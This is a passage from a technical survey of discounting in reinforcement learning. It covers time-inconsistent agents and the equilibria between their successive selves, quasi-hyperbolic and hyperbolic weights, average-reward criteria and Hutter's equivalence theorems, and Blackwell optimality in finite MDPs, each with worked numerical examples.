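In the truncated problem, with rewards cut off after step T, self T stops, self T−1 waits, self T−2 stops, and so on. An odd T therefore gives the odd-step equilibrium and an even T gives the even-step one. The full sequence does not converge as T grows, so the proof needs a subsequence, and the choice of subsequence determines which equilibrium we get.

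There are further equilibria if we allow randomisation. For example, suppose the self at each step k ≥ 2 stops with probability 1 − 1/k². Then every self is indifferent between stopping and waiting, and the first self expects 1/2 whether it stops or waits.

Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first self can choose which equilibrium the agent follows, since it moves first, and that it should choose the even-step policy, which yields 2/3. But if the second self may also choose, it will prefer the odd-step policy, under which it waits and the third self stops for 3/4. The third self has the same reason to switch back. If every self picks its favourite equilibrium, the agent never stops, just like the naive planner, so the first self's choice helps only if the later selves treat it as binding.

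Lattimore and Hutter also say that the equilibrium is unique if every self assigns different values to any two policies. This is true when there is a last step, because working backwards then gives a single answer, but it isn't true in general. Suppose the planner keeps its weights of 1 on the current and next rewards, but gives a reward s steps away the weight 0.01^(s−1) for s ≥ 2. Every self now strictly ranks all the stopping times, but the incentives to stop or wait are unchanged, so both equilibria remain.

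Tie-breaking rules don't settle the matter either. Skalse and Abate single out the sophisticated policy that randomises evenly between equally good actions. This policy is unique in their setting, where every episode ends within a fixed number of steps. But no self is indifferent between actions in the two-step planner's two deterministic equilibria, so there are no ties to break.

Ties cause a separate problem. Suppose the second self is indifferent between a good action and a bad one, and the first self wants to enter the situation only if the second self will choose the good one. "Enter, then choose the good action" and "stay out, then choose the bad action" can both be sophisticated. A policy that mixes them step by step usually isn't, because the first self won't be indifferent between entering and staying out. Skalse and Abate prove that such cases occur with hyperbolic discounting.

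Lattimore and Hutter leave the choice between equilibria open. They see it as another reason to use time-consistent discounting.

### Savings, generations and quasi-hyperbolic weights

Economists studied games between successive selves long before reinforcement learning researchers did. Lattimore and Hutter credit Robert Pollak (1968), Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari (1973) and Steven Goldman (1980) with existence results in Strotz's setting. Also in 1968, Edmund Phelps and Pollak studied saving by successive generations that each care more about themselves than about their descendants. In 1997, David Laibson applied the same form of discounting to a single consumer.

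Their weights, now called *quasi-hyperbolic*, are

1, βδ, βδ², βδ³, …

with β and δ between 0 and 1. They are geometric except for the extra drop β between now and the next step. Seen from today, a reward in two days is worth δ times the same reward tomorrow. When tomorrow comes, the ratio is βδ.

Knowing about this bias can make an agent worse off. Suppose β = 1/2 and δ = 1, and the agent can collect one reward, which is 4 at the first step, 7 at the second, 12 at the third or 20 at the fourth. The naive agent values the later 20 at 10, so it passes up the 4 and the 7 but takes the 12. The sophisticated agent knows that its third self will take the 12. Its second self would therefore compare 7 now with 12/2 = 6 and take the 7. Its first self foresees this, compares 4 with 7/2 = 3.5 and takes the 4. By the first self's weights, the sophisticated agent gets 4, the naive agent 6 and the resolute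 agent 10.

Balbus, Reffett and Woźny (2022), in *Time-consistent equilibria in dynamic models with recursive payoffs and behavioral discounting*, note that economic theory has concentrated on quasi-hyperbolic weights, although several empirical studies support more general forms of present bias. For saving problems, they look for stationary equilibria, in which consumption depends only on current wealth.

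A deterministic stationary equilibrium is a stronger requirement than what Lattimore and Hutter prove, and it can fail to exist. Suppose the agent can stop for a reward of 2, which ends the problem, or wait for a reward of 1 and face the same choice again. It gives the current reward weight 1 and the next one weight 0.9, and ignores later ones. If its later selves would all stop, the current self does better by waiting, since 1 + 0.9·2 = 2.8 is more than 2. If they would all wait, it does better by stopping, since 1 + 0.9·1 = 1.9 is less than 2. So no deterministic stationary policy is an equilibrium. Stopping at every second step is an equilibrium, and so is stopping with probability 1/9 at every step.

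Balbus and colleagues prove that stationary equilibria exist with quasi-hyperbolic weights even if wealth grows deterministically. For more general weights, they require next period's wealth to be random enough that no single level has positive probability, and they note that counterexamples exist without this condition. In their equilibria, a self that is indifferent between two levels of saving chooses the higher one, which earlier selves prefer. They also show how to approximate equilibria for hyperbolic weights with models in which the conflict between selves affects only finitely many delays.

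### Computing an equilibrium

Lattimore and Hutter's proof doesn't give a way to compute an equilibrium, because it doesn't identify the convergent subsequence. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) gives a constructive proof for agents that discount geometrically at every step, but with a factor that changes with age. For example, an agent with factor 0.95 at step 0 prefers a reward of 110 at step 4 to a reward of 100 at step 3, because their discounted values are 89.6 and 85.7. If its factor falls to 0.75 at step 1, it then prefers the reward of 100, because the values are now 46.4 for the larger reward and 56.3 for the smaller.

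Gan and colleagues assume a finite MDP and a discount factor that converges as the agent ages. Usually, a small change in the factor doesn't change which policies are optimal, so from some step T on, every self can follow the same policy, and this is an equilibrium among them. The method then solves for the earlier selves backwards from T, as in a finite problem. Because each earlier self has its own discount factor, it must value all the later steps separately, so the method computes about T²/2 tables of values instead of T.

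The argument can fail if several policies tie at the limiting discount factor but have different values at other factors. The selves might then keep switching between these policies forever. Gan and colleagues therefore also study ε-equilibria, which exist under milder assumptions and in which no self can gain more than ε by deviating. The running time of their algorithm depends on how fast the discount factor converges.

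Gan and colleagues show that, even when the constructive proof applies, computing an equilibrium is EXPTIME-hard, meaning it takes exponential time in the worst case. With a constant discount factor, computing an optimal policy takes only polynomial time.

### Learning with non-geometric discounts

Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, brought hyperbolic discounting into deep reinforcement learning. Their method uses the fact that hyperbolic weights are averages of geometric ones. For example,

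1/(1+t) = ∫ γ^t dγ, with the integral running from 0 to 1.

The system learns a separate value for each of several geometric discount factors and acts on the weighted average of those values. Its policy depends only on the current state, so it applies the full hyperbolic weights again at every step, as a naive agent does.

The match with the naive agent isn't exact, because each value is based on the future behavior that is optimal for its own discount factor. In the gym example, the values for small γ are based on the agent going home after buying the membership, and the values for large γ are based on it exercising. Averaging over all γ makes buying seem worth about 1.76, although the best single plan is worth 1. The agent still buys the membership and then goes home.

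Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, instead let the policy depend on time. They interpret the discount function S(t) as the probability that the task is still running at time t. An agent still active at time t gives a reward at a later time τ the weight S(τ)/S(t). This is the first self's weight divided by S(t), which does not depend on τ, so all selves agree and the agent is resolute.

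In this interpretation, hyperbolic weights come from uncertainty about risk. Suppose the chance of termination per unit of time is constant but unknown, and the agent's belief about it is a gamma distribution with parameters α₀ and β₀. Then

S(t) = 1/(1 + t/β₀)^α₀,

and the expected risk at time t is α₀/(β₀ + t). With α₀ = 2 and β₀ = 10, the risk falls from 0.2 at the start to 0.1 after 10 units of time. The agent becomes more patient because its survival is evidence that the task is safe.

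Schultheis and colleagues train a neural network to satisfy the continuous-time version of Bellman's equation. Training it this way requires a known model of the environment. In a simulated investment problem, the agent first spends its income and later invests it. In another problem, the agent first moves to a small nearby reward and later leaves for a larger, distant one. The researchers call these changes preference reversals, but the agent expected them from the start, so its plan did not change.

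In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) combine general discounting with risk aversion. Their agent is resolute too, because it maximises an objective fixed at the start of the episode. It keeps track of the time and of the rewards it has received, since its willingness to take a further gamble may depend on its total so far. They prove that when the horizon is finite and known, working backwards with this extra information gives an optimal policy.

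Discounting and risk aversion interact in a small grid problem. The agent chooses one of six targets, whose rewards come after 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 steps. The fourth target pays a fixed amount, and the other five are gambles. A risk-neutral agent picks the second target with γ = 0.8 and the first with hyperbolic weights. A strongly risk-averse agent picks the fourth with γ = 0.8 and the sixth with hyperbolic weights. Hyperbolic weights fall faster at first than those with γ = 0.8 but more slowly later, so they lead the risk-neutral agent to the nearest gamble and the risk-averse agent to a distant gamble with little risk.

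Moghimi and colleagues also tested a risk-neutral version on 50 Atari games, using hyperbolic weights 1/(1 + 0.05t) approximated with ten geometric discount factors. They trained each agent three times per game, for 10 million steps each time.

| Compared with | Games in which the resolute agent scored higher | Median improvement |
|---|---|---|
| The method of Fedus and colleagues | 39 | 18.14% |
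| The same method with time as an input | 33 | 8.02% |
| A single geometric discount, γ = 0.99 | 40 | 51.3% |
| Ten geometric discounts, acting only on the largest | 36 | 17.0% |

The second row is the fairest test of the change in objective, because both agents know the time. The median improvement there is less than half that in the first row, so much of the first row's gain probably comes from knowing the time.

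The scores are also undiscounted totals, which neither agent was trying to maximise. At the start, the resolute agent values a reward one step later at 1/1.05, or about 95%, of an immediate one. After 1,000 steps, exact hyperbolic discounting raises this ratio to about 99.9%, while the naive agent still uses 95%. Greater patience late in a game may therefore explain part of the remaining gain. It may not explain all of it, since the agent that acts on the largest discount factor is patient throughout and still scored lower in 36 games, although its lack of access to the current time may also have lowered its scores.

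None of these three systems is sophisticated. Moghimi and colleagues cite Bayraktar and colleagues (2024), who take the sophisticated approach and look for an equilibrium between an agent's present and future selves.

### What behaviour reveals about preferences

Lattimore and Hutter construct a case meant to show that no choice of weights lets us describe a sophisticated agent as maximising a discounted sum of rewards. A coin toss decides whether the agent faces their original path or a copy in which the tempting reward of 3 is only 1. On the copy, the second self values waiting at 6 and the tempting reward at 3, so it waits, and the first self can safely go right for a value of 9. The agent therefore chooses the rewards 4, 0, 0 on the original path and 1, 1, 3 on the copy, although both streams are available on both paths.

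Under a single set of weights, the two streams can't each have a strictly higher value than the other. They can have equal value, though, and with weights of 3, 3 and 2 the agent's choices are optimal only because they tie with the alternatives. Raising the 4 on the copy to 4.1 leaves the sophisticated agent's behavior unchanged, but its policy is then optimal only if all the weights are zero.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour. Skalse and Abate ask how much an observer can infer if they know the environment, the discount function and the exact probability of every action. They assume that agents choose better actions more often, with probabilities proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's value as the naive, resolute or sophisticated agent calculates it. For naive and sophisticated agents, the observer can learn only the differences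 between the values of the actions in each state.

In the gym example with β = 1, buying is worth 1 more than staying at home, so the naive agent buys with probability 0.73. Exercising is worth 1 less than going home, so it exercises with probability 0.27. A second agent enjoys buying the membership (reward 1), dislikes exercising (reward −1) and gets no later benefit. The differences are again 1 and −1, so it behaves identically. If both discounted geometrically with γ = 0.9, however, the first would want to buy the membership and exercise, whereas the second would want to buy it and go home.

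Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. In any environment of bounded length where the agent can influence which states it reaches, every reward function has an alternative that produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under geometric discounting with factor γ, unless γ equals the agent's discount ratio between the first two steps. So an observer who wants to help people act on their long-term preferences can't infer those preferences from such behaviour alone.

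Observations from other environments may help. A gym contract with compulsory visits would be worth 1 to the first person and 0.5 to the second, so the first would sign more often. Skalse and Abate cite earlier work that combines environments in this way for geometric discounting.

Schultheis and colleagues study the reverse problem, where the observer knows the rewards and wants to infer the discount function. They use the times when the agent switches actions, because both actions must have the same value at those times. In simulations with slightly noisy switching times, the method's error was low near the true parameters. But they assume a resolute agent and haven't yet tried the method on people.

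## Average reward, and when it agrees with discounted value

An agent that maximises its average reward doesn't need a discount. The average over the first m steps is

U_m = (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_m) / m,

and a policy's *average reward* is the limit of U_m as m goes to infinity, if that limit exists. (When chance is involved, we average the expected rewards.) Every step counts equally, so nobody has to choose a discount factor or a horizon. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does the average.

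### Averages that never settle

Suppose rewards come in runs of ones and zeros that double in length: 1, 00, 1111, 00000000, and so on. After 3, 15 and 63 steps, when a run of zeros ends, the average reward is exactly 1/3. After 7, 31 and 127 steps, when a run of ones ends, it is 0.714, 0.677 and 0.669. The average keeps swinging between 1/3 and about 2/3, so it has no limit.

An agent can produce such swings by its own choices. In an example from the IISc lecture *Infinite Horizon Average Cost MDPs*, one state gives a reward of 2 per step, another gives −2, and the agent can move between them freely. If it spends 1 step in the first state, 3 in the second, 9 in the first, 27 in the second and so on, its average reward swings between −1 and about 1. A stationary policy, whose action depends only on the current state, can't cause such swings when there are finitely many states.

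The usual remedy is to use a lower or an upper limit. The lower limit is the limit, as m grows, of the greatest lower bound on the averages from step m onwards. The upper limit is defined the same way, but with the least upper bound. For bounded rewards both exist, and they are equal exactly when the ordinary limit exists. In the doubling example they are 1/3 and 2/3.

Policies can rank differently under the lower and upper limits of average reward. A steady reward of 0.5 ranks above the doubling runs under the lower limit and below them under the upper limit. *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs* (Hong and Tewari, 2025) uses the lower limit, which is the cautious choice.

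### Discounted values that never settle

The average reward can also converge when the discounted value does not. With rewards 1, 0, 1, 0, …, the average converges to 1/2. But an agent with a geometric discount γ values the future at 1/(1+γ) just before a reward of 1 and at γ/(1+γ) just before a reward of 0. With γ = 0.95, the value alternates forever between 0.513 and 0.487.

The gap is larger if each run is one step longer than the last: 1, 00, 111, 0000, and so on. The average reward still converges to 1/2, because late runs are short compared with everything before them. But at the start of a run of several hundred steps, an agent with γ = 0.95 puts nearly all its discount weight on rewards within that run. The agent's discounted value is therefore close to 1 at the start of a late run of ones and close to 0 at the start of a late run of zeros.

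The table shows how V_k, the value of the rewards from step k on, changes as k grows, for the discounts from Hutter's comparison.

| Rewards | Average U_m | Geometric, γ = 0.95 | Quadratic, 1/(k(k+1)) | Near-harmonic, 1/(k ln² k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 1/2 | Alternates: 0.513, 0.487 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Runs of 1, 2, 3, 4, … | 1/2 | Swings between 0 and 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Runs of 1, 2, 4, 8, … | Swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | Swings between 0 and 1 | Swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | 1/2 |

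Under the quadratic discount, V_k converges in the same rows as the average. It converges less often under the geometric discount and more often under the near-harmonic discount.

### Hutter's equivalence theorems

Hutter proved in 2006 that this pattern is general. His theorems hold for every sequence of bounded rewards, so they require no assumptions about the environment. The discount weights must be summable and never increase.

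The theorems depend on how fast Γ_k/γ_k grows, where Γ_k is the weight remaining from step k on. Hutter calls this ratio the *quasi-horizon*, and it is closely related to the effective horizon. It is 1/(1−γ) at every k for a geometric discount, k+1 for the quadratic discount, and about k ln k for the near-harmonic discount.

- **From average to discounted value.** If the quasi-horizon grows at least in proportion to k, and U_m converges, then V_k converges to the same limit.
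- **From discounted value to average.** If the quasi-horizon grows at most in proportion to k, and V_k converges, then U_m converges to the same limit.
- **Equality.** If both limits exist, they are equal, however the quasi-horizon grows.

Power discounts, including the quadratic one, satisfy both growth conditions, so under them either limit exists exactly when the other does.

The first proof writes the discounted value in terms of averages. Let δ_j = γ_j − γ_{j+1} be the drop in weight after step j. The weight γ_i is the sum of all the drops from step i on, so

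Γ_k V_k = Σ δ_j (r_k + … + r_j) = Σ δ_j [j U_j − (k−1) U_{k−1}], with the sums running over j = k, k+1, …

Suppose that all the averages from U_{k−1} on are within ε of their limit. Adding up the errors shows that V_k is within

(1 + 2(k−1)γ_k/Γ_k) ε

of the same limit. Under the quadratic discount, the factor in front of ε is always below 3, so V_k converges. Under a geometric discount, it is 1 + 2(k−1)(1−γ), which grows without limit, so the bound becomes useless.

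The second proof builds an average from discounted values. Because the discount weights never increase, we can add up V_k, V_{k+1}, …, V_m with non-negative multipliers that give every reward from step k to step m the same weight. The terms for rewards after step m sum to a multiple of V_{m+1}, which is also close to the limit, so we can subtract them. If the quasi-horizon grows at most in proportion to k, the subtraction increases the error only by a bounded factor. The average over the second half of any long period is therefore close to the limit, and joining such periods together gives the average from the first step.

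Most discounts satisfy at least one of the two growth conditions, so equality holds for them. The exceptions have horizons that alternate between growing faster than k and growing more slowly. Their quasi-horizons are large compared with k at arbitrarily late steps. The first proof still works at those steps, so V_k approaches the limit of the averages along them. If V_k has a limit, it therefore equals the limit of the averages.

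### Why linear growth is the boundary

Late runs of ones or zeros must be short compared with the agent's age for the average reward to converge, and short compared with its horizon for the discounted value to converge. These requirements are the same if the horizon is proportional to age.

Hutter shows that neither growth condition can be weakened. For every non-increasing discount that violates one of them, he constructs rewards for which one limit exists and the other doesn't.

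If the horizon is too short, a run of rewards can fill it without affecting the average. Suppose γ = 0.95 and the rewards are runs of 14 ones separated by longer and longer gaps of zeros. The average reward goes to 0, but the discounted value is above 0.5 at the start of every run.

If the horizon is too long, a long run of rewards can change the average with little effect on the discounted value. Suppose the agent receives reward 1 from step k to step 2k, then reward 0 until a much later step, when the pattern repeats from that step. The average is at least about 1/2 at the end of each run and falls below 1/4 before the next. Under the near-harmonic discount, a run that starts at step 1,000,000 has about 5% of the remaining weight, and later runs have less. If the runs are far enough apart, V_k goes to 0.

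The weights also have to be non-increasing. If all odd steps have weight zero, the rewards 1, 0, 1, 0, … have discounted value 0 at every step, although their average is 1/2. Requiring only that successive weights become nearly equal isn't enough. Hutter gives the weights (2 + cos(π√(2k)))/k², which rise and fall in step with the runs of length 1, 2, 3, 4, … (He gives the resulting value as 1/2 − 1/π, or about 0.18. With these weights it should be 1/2 − 1/(2π), or about 0.34, but either way it differs from the average of 1/2.)

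The theorems compare two measures of the same policy's distant future, but they don't imply that maximising one measure also maximises the other. In the earlier example, an agent chooses between earning 1 per step and investing for 14 unrewarded steps to earn 2 per step afterwards. Under both measures, the long-run value is 2 for investing and 1 for not investing. An agent with γ = 0.95 still doesn't invest, because it maximises its value now, not the limit of its later values.

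### Raising the discount factor towards one

We can also compute the discounted value from the first step and let γ approach 1. *Uniform value in Dynamic Programming* (2008) states that the lower and upper limits of the normalised discounted value then lie between the lower and upper limits of the average reward. So if the average converges, the discounted value converges to the same number. For bounded rewards, the converse also holds, by a *Tauberian theorem* described in *Lack of Equality between Abel and Cesàro Limits in Discrete Optimal Control* (2020).

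For the runs that double in length, neither the average reward nor the discounted value converges. The average keeps moving between 1/3 and 2/3 as the horizon grows, while the discounted value keeps moving only between about 0.497 and 0.503 as γ approaches 1. *Examples concerning Abel and Cesàro limits* (Bishop, Feinberg and Zhang, 2013) constructs sequences for every possible combination of equalities and strict inequalities among the four limits.

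These inequalities give a short proof that every finite MDP has an average-optimal stationary policy. For each γ, some deterministic stationary policy is best from every state. There are only finitely many such policies, so one of them is best for a sequence of discount factors that approaches 1. Along that sequence, this policy's discounted value converges to its average reward, and no other policy has a higher discounted value. By the inequalities, the lower limit of any other policy's average reward can't be higher either, even if that policy uses the whole history.

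### Infinitely many states

The proof fails with infinitely many states because there are then infinitely many deterministic stationary policies. *On the existence of optimal stationary policies for average Markov decision processes* (Xia, Guo and Cao, 2020) discusses an example from Martin Puterman's textbook. The agent starts in state 1. In each state s, it can stay for a reward of 1 − 1/s or move to state s+1 for no reward.

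A deterministic stationary policy either moves on forever, with average 0, or stays forever in some state s, with average 1 − 1/s. None of them reaches 1. But an agent can stay s times in each state s before moving on. Its rewards are then

0, 0, 1/2, 1/2, 0, 2/3, 2/3, 2/3, 0, …

By the time it leaves state s, its average reward is (s−1)/(s+3), which converges to 1 as s grows. The average is 0.69 for s = 10, 0.96 for s = 100 and 0.996 for s = 1,000.

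To follow this policy, the agent has to count how often it has stayed. The agent can avoid counting by randomising. If it stays in state s with probability s/(s+1), it stays s times on average before moving on, and its average reward again converges to 1. So the claim in IISc's lecture that every stationary policy falls short of 1 is true only of deterministic stationary policies.

In other problems, no stationary policy is optimal, even a randomised one. *An Example in Denumerable Decision Processes* (Fisher and Ross, 1968) describes a problem in which the best policy is non-stationary and beats every stationary one. IISc's lecture includes a problem in which the gap between the best policy and the stationary ones is large. The agent climbs to a level i of its choice without reward, then returns to the bottom with a reward of 2 per step, so a successful trip averages about 1 per step. Each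 time the agent turns around at level i, it has a small chance, say 1/(4i²), of falling into a state where it never receives reward again.

A stationary policy either climbs forever or faces the same risk of falling on every trip, so that it eventually falls with certainty. Its average reward is 0 in both cases. An agent that climbs one level higher on each trip faces a smaller risk each time. It never falls with probability 3/4 × 15/16 × 35/36 × … = 2/π, or about 0.64, so its expected average reward is also about 0.64.

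If the agent can choose s only once, there may be no optimal policy. Suppose it moves along the states without reward until it settles in one of them, after which it gets 1 − 1/s at every step. Every policy, including randomised and history-dependent ones, then has an average reward below 1, although the supremum is 1. For any ε > 0, settling in a state s > 1/ε is ε-optimal. This is the delay problem again, with a reward at every step after settling instead of a single reward.

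As in the undiscounted delay problem, the compactness proof fails because the value isn't continuous. Two policies can agree for any finite number of steps and still have very different averages. Xia and colleagues prove existence when the average is continuous. For example, suppose staying in state s gives reward −1/s and moving on gives reward 0. The average reward from settling in state s approaches 0 as s grows, and moving on forever also averages 0, so moving on forever is optimal.

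### When discounted plans have a bad average

Maximizing discounted reward with a high discount factor doesn't always lead to a high average reward. Ross's *Non-Discounted Denumerable Markovian Decision Models* gives a counterexample in terms of costs. In the version with rewards, the agent earns 1/2 per step until it switches. If it switches after n steps, it earns 1 per step for the next n steps and nothing after that.

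Never switching has an average of 1/2, and switching at any time has an average of 0. With a geometric discount, however, switching after n steps has the normalised value

½(1 − γ^n) + γ^n(1 − γ^n) = ½ + ½γ^n − γ^(2n).

This exceeds 1/2 as soon as γ^n is below 1/2, so for every γ the best plan is to switch eventually. For γ close to 1, the best time to switch is when γ^n is about 1/4, which for γ = 0.99 is after 138 steps. Raising γ only postpones the switch, so the agent's average reward is 0 for every γ below 1.

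As γ goes to 1, the best discounted value converges to 9/16, but the best average is 1/2. This is consistent with the Tauberian theorem because the theorem concerns a single sequence of rewards, and here the best policy changes with γ. *Lack of Equality between Abel and Cesàro Limits in Discrete Optimal Control* constructs a similar gap in a control problem on a compact set. Even when one policy is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1, it may not be optimal for the average, as Flynn (1974) showed in *Averaging vs. Discounting in Dynamic Programming*.

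Ross also gives a condition that rules out his counterexample. Suppose that, for some sequence of discount factors approaching 1, the best unnormalised discounted values of any two states never differ by more than a fixed amount. Then some deterministic stationary policy is average-optimal, and we can obtain one as a limit of discount-optimal policies. The counterexample fails this condition because an agent that has used up its income is worse off by an amount that grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

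### Indifference to any finite stretch

Changing the first million rewards doesn't change the average reward. If they change by at most 1 each, U_m changes by at most 1,000,000/m, which goes to zero as m grows. *Average Optimality in Nonhomogeneous Infinite Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2011) notes that a plan can therefore start with poor decisions and still be average-optimal.

An agent can make infinitely many mistakes without lowering its long-run average reward, provided the mistakes become rare enough. An agent that loses a reward of 1 at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on has lost 1,000 after a million steps, or 0.001 per step. The loss per step tends to zero even though the total loss grows without bound.

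This indifference also allows endless procrastination. In the investment problem, investing at step 1 and investing at step 1,000,000 both have an average of 2, so the agent never has a reason to invest now instead of at the next step. If it postpones forever, it averages 1. In the original delay problem, where the agent receives at most one payment, every policy has an average of 0, so all policies are optimal, including the one that never stops. Finer criteria, such as bias, break some of these ties by comparing rewards that don't affect the average.

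### The dispute over discounting in continuing tasks

*Continuing tasks*, such as routing internet packets or controlling the temperature of a data centre, have no natural end. Researchers commonly use a geometric discount for them. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) argued for maximising average reward instead in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*.

The argument concerns agents that use *function approximation*, for example a neural network that can't represent every policy. The usual definition requires a discount-optimal policy to be best from every state. A finite MDP has such a policy if all policies are available, but may not if only some are. Suppose a robot has to use the same action in the kitchen and in the hall, but one action is better from the kitchen and another from the hall. Neither policy is better from both states, so we need to decide how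 much each state matters.

Naik and colleagues consider weighting each state by how often the policy visits it in the long run. The discount then drops out. If the starting state has the policy's long-run distribution, so does the state at every later step, and the expected reward is always the policy's average r̄. The normalised discounted value is therefore

(1−γ)(r̄ + γr̄ + γ²r̄ + …) = r̄

for every γ. White (2017), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, had also linked a constant discount to an average-reward goal.

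Ordinary discounted algorithms may not maximise the average, because they choose the action with the highest discounted value in the current state, which depends on γ. In an example by Naik and colleagues, going left gives a reward of 1 immediately and going right gives a reward of 2 at the fifth step. If both routes return to the start after five steps, their average rewards per step are 0.2 and 0.4. But the agent goes right only if 2γ⁴ exceeds 1, which requires γ to be above about 0.84. Naik and colleagues accept that a high enough γ gives a policy that maximises the average in any finite MDP, but object that the required γ depends on the unknown environment and that many algorithms become unstable as γ approaches 1.

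The title of Naik and colleagues' paper claims more than this argument shows. The discounted value from a fixed starting state, or a fixed distribution over starting states, ranks all policies, so maximising it is an ordinary optimisation problem. Naik and colleagues reject this objective because it gives too much weight to the beginning of an agent's life. That objection is weaker if delay has a real drawback, such as the risk of a breakdown.

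They also claim that average reward guarantees a best representable policy, because it ranks all policies on one scale, but a ranking doesn't guarantee a maximum. Policies represented by neural networks often give every action a positive probability. In the left-or-right example, such policies can have an average reward as close to 0.4 as we like, but none reaches it.

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that the discount factor γ should ideally come from the task, but that lowering it generally makes deep reinforcement learning much more stable, even when the goal involves no discounting. In practice, researchers therefore often treat γ as a setting of the algorithm.

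### Using a discount to approximate the average

Average-reward problems are harder to learn partly because their Bellman operator isn't a contraction. The equation for the best average J and the bias v(s), which measures how good it is to start in state s, is

J + v(s) = max over actions a of [r(s,a) + E v(s′)].

Adding the same constant to every v(s) gives another solution. *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (2026) reports that the theory of one standard family of learning methods is still less developed for average reward than for discounted reward.

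One way around this is to solve a discounted problem with γ close to 1. Hong and Tewari do this for MDPs whose rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features. They assume that the equation above has a solution, so that the best average is the same from every state. The approximation then has a known error:

|(1−γ)V_γ(s) − J| ≤ (1−γ) · span(v),

where V_γ(s) is the best discounted value before normalisation and span(v) is the largest difference in v between two states.

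The proof starts from the average-optimal policy, whose expected reward at each step is J plus the current v minus the expected next v. When we add up the discounted differences between its rewards and J, most of the v terms cancel, leaving v at the start minus a weighted average of later values of v. This difference can't exceed the span in size. Any other policy's expected reward at each step is at most J plus the current v minus its expected next v, so the same upper bound applies to all policies.

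The diner who chooses between pizza and Chinese food gets the best average reward, 0.9, by alternating. Having just eaten Chinese food is worth 0.1 more than having just eaten pizza, so the span is 0.1. With γ = 1/2, the bound on the difference between the best discounted value and the best average is 0.05. The best discounted values are 13/15 and 14/15, which each differ from 0.9 by about 0.033.

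The identity used by Naik and colleagues turns this into a guarantee about the policy. In a finite MDP, a stationary policy's average reward is a weighted average of its normalised discounted values. If the policy is discount-optimal, each of these values is at least J − (1−γ) · span(v), so its average reward is too. In the left-or-right example, the span is 3.2 and the wrong route yields 0.2 less reward per step on average, so any γ above 0.9375 guarantees the correct choice. The true threshold is lower, at about 0.84.

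This guarantee requires some knowledge of the span, so Hong and Tewari assume that the learner knows the span or an upper bound on it. Their method also limits the span of its value estimates, which reduces the data it needs to learn. Over T steps, its total loss compared with the best average reward grows roughly in proportion to √T, so the average loss per step goes to zero. Several earlier algorithms use the same reduction, and *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning* (2026) describes it as the basis of many previous analyses.

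The two criteria match exactly when, at every step and whatever the agent does, it has probability 1−γ of being sent back to the start. A cycle between restarts then lasts 1/(1−γ) steps on average, or 20 steps when γ = 0.95. The expected reward per cycle equals the discounted value in the same problem without restarts, because a reward t steps into a cycle arrives only if no restart happens first, which has probability γ^t. The average reward per step is therefore (1−γ) times that value. Ross used this to turn such average-cost problems into discounted ones, and *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (2025) uses it in the other direction, to show that a hard discounted problem has an equally hard average-reward version.

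Both the approximation and the exact match rely on the agent being able to recover from its mistakes. If one wrong action can end reward forever, the best average reward depends on the current state, and the equation with a single J has no solution. General history-based environments include many such cases.

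## Blackwell optimality in finite decision processes

Suppose an agent has to choose once between a bonus and training. The bonus pays 5 now and 1 at every later step. Training pays nothing now and 2 at every later step. With a geometric discount γ and without normalisation, the two options are worth

bonus = 5 + γ/(1−γ), training = 2γ/(1−γ).

Training is better when γ/(1−γ) > 5, that is, when γ > 5/6. A policy is *Blackwell optimal* if, for some threshold below 1, it is optimal for every γ between that threshold and 1, so training is Blackwell optimal. It also has the higher average reward, 2 compared with 1.

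Now suppose that training also leads to only 1 per step. The bonus is then worth 5 more for every γ, so taking it is Blackwell optimal. Both options have a *gain*, or long-run average reward, of 1, but they differ in *bias*, the total amount by which a policy's rewards exceed or fall short of its gain. Taking the bonus has a bias of 5 − 1 = 4, and training has a bias of 0 − 1 = −1.

Blackwell optimality therefore rules out the endless procrastination that average reward allows. For instance, in the investment problem with 14 unrewarded steps, investing immediately is the best policy for every γ above about 0.952.

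### Why a Blackwell optimal policy exists

Blackwell (1962), in *Discrete Dynamic Programming*, studied MDPs with finitely many states and actions. He simplified Ronald Howard's analysis of the undiscounted case by treating that case as the limit of discounted problems. He proved that a single deterministic stationary policy is optimal for every γ close enough to 1. The proof has three steps.

1. **Values are ratios of polynomials.** Under a stationary policy with expected rewards r and transition matrix P, the values of the states satisfy v = r + γPv. This is a system of n linear equations for n states. By Cramer's rule, each value is a ratio of two determinants, which are polynomials in γ. The denominator is never zero for γ below 1.

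2. **Values cross finitely often.** The difference between two policies' values in a given state is also a ratio of polynomials. It is either zero for every γ or zero for only finitely many. There are finitely many states and deterministic stationary policies, so there are finitely many crossings in total. Let γ₀ be the last one below 1, or 0 if there are none. Between γ₀ and 1, no two policies change places in any state.

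3. **One winner stays ahead.** Pick any γ between γ₀ and 1. By the Bellman argument for discounted problems, some deterministic stationary policy is best from every state at this γ. It is at least as good as every other such policy all the way up to 1. At each of those discount factors, some deterministic stationary policy is also best among all history-based policies, so the winner is too.

A Blackwell optimal policy is also average-optimal, by the earlier comparison of discounted values with averages as γ approaches 1.

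There may be several crossings before the last one. Suppose the agent can accept or refuse a deal that pays 3 now, costs 10 at the next step and pays 8 at the step after that. The deal is worth

3 − 10γ + 8γ² = (1 − 2γ)(3 − 4γ).

The agent should accept if γ is below 1/2, refuse if it is between 1/2 and 3/4, and accept again above 3/4. We therefore can't find a Blackwell optimal policy by raising γ until the best policy seems to stop changing.

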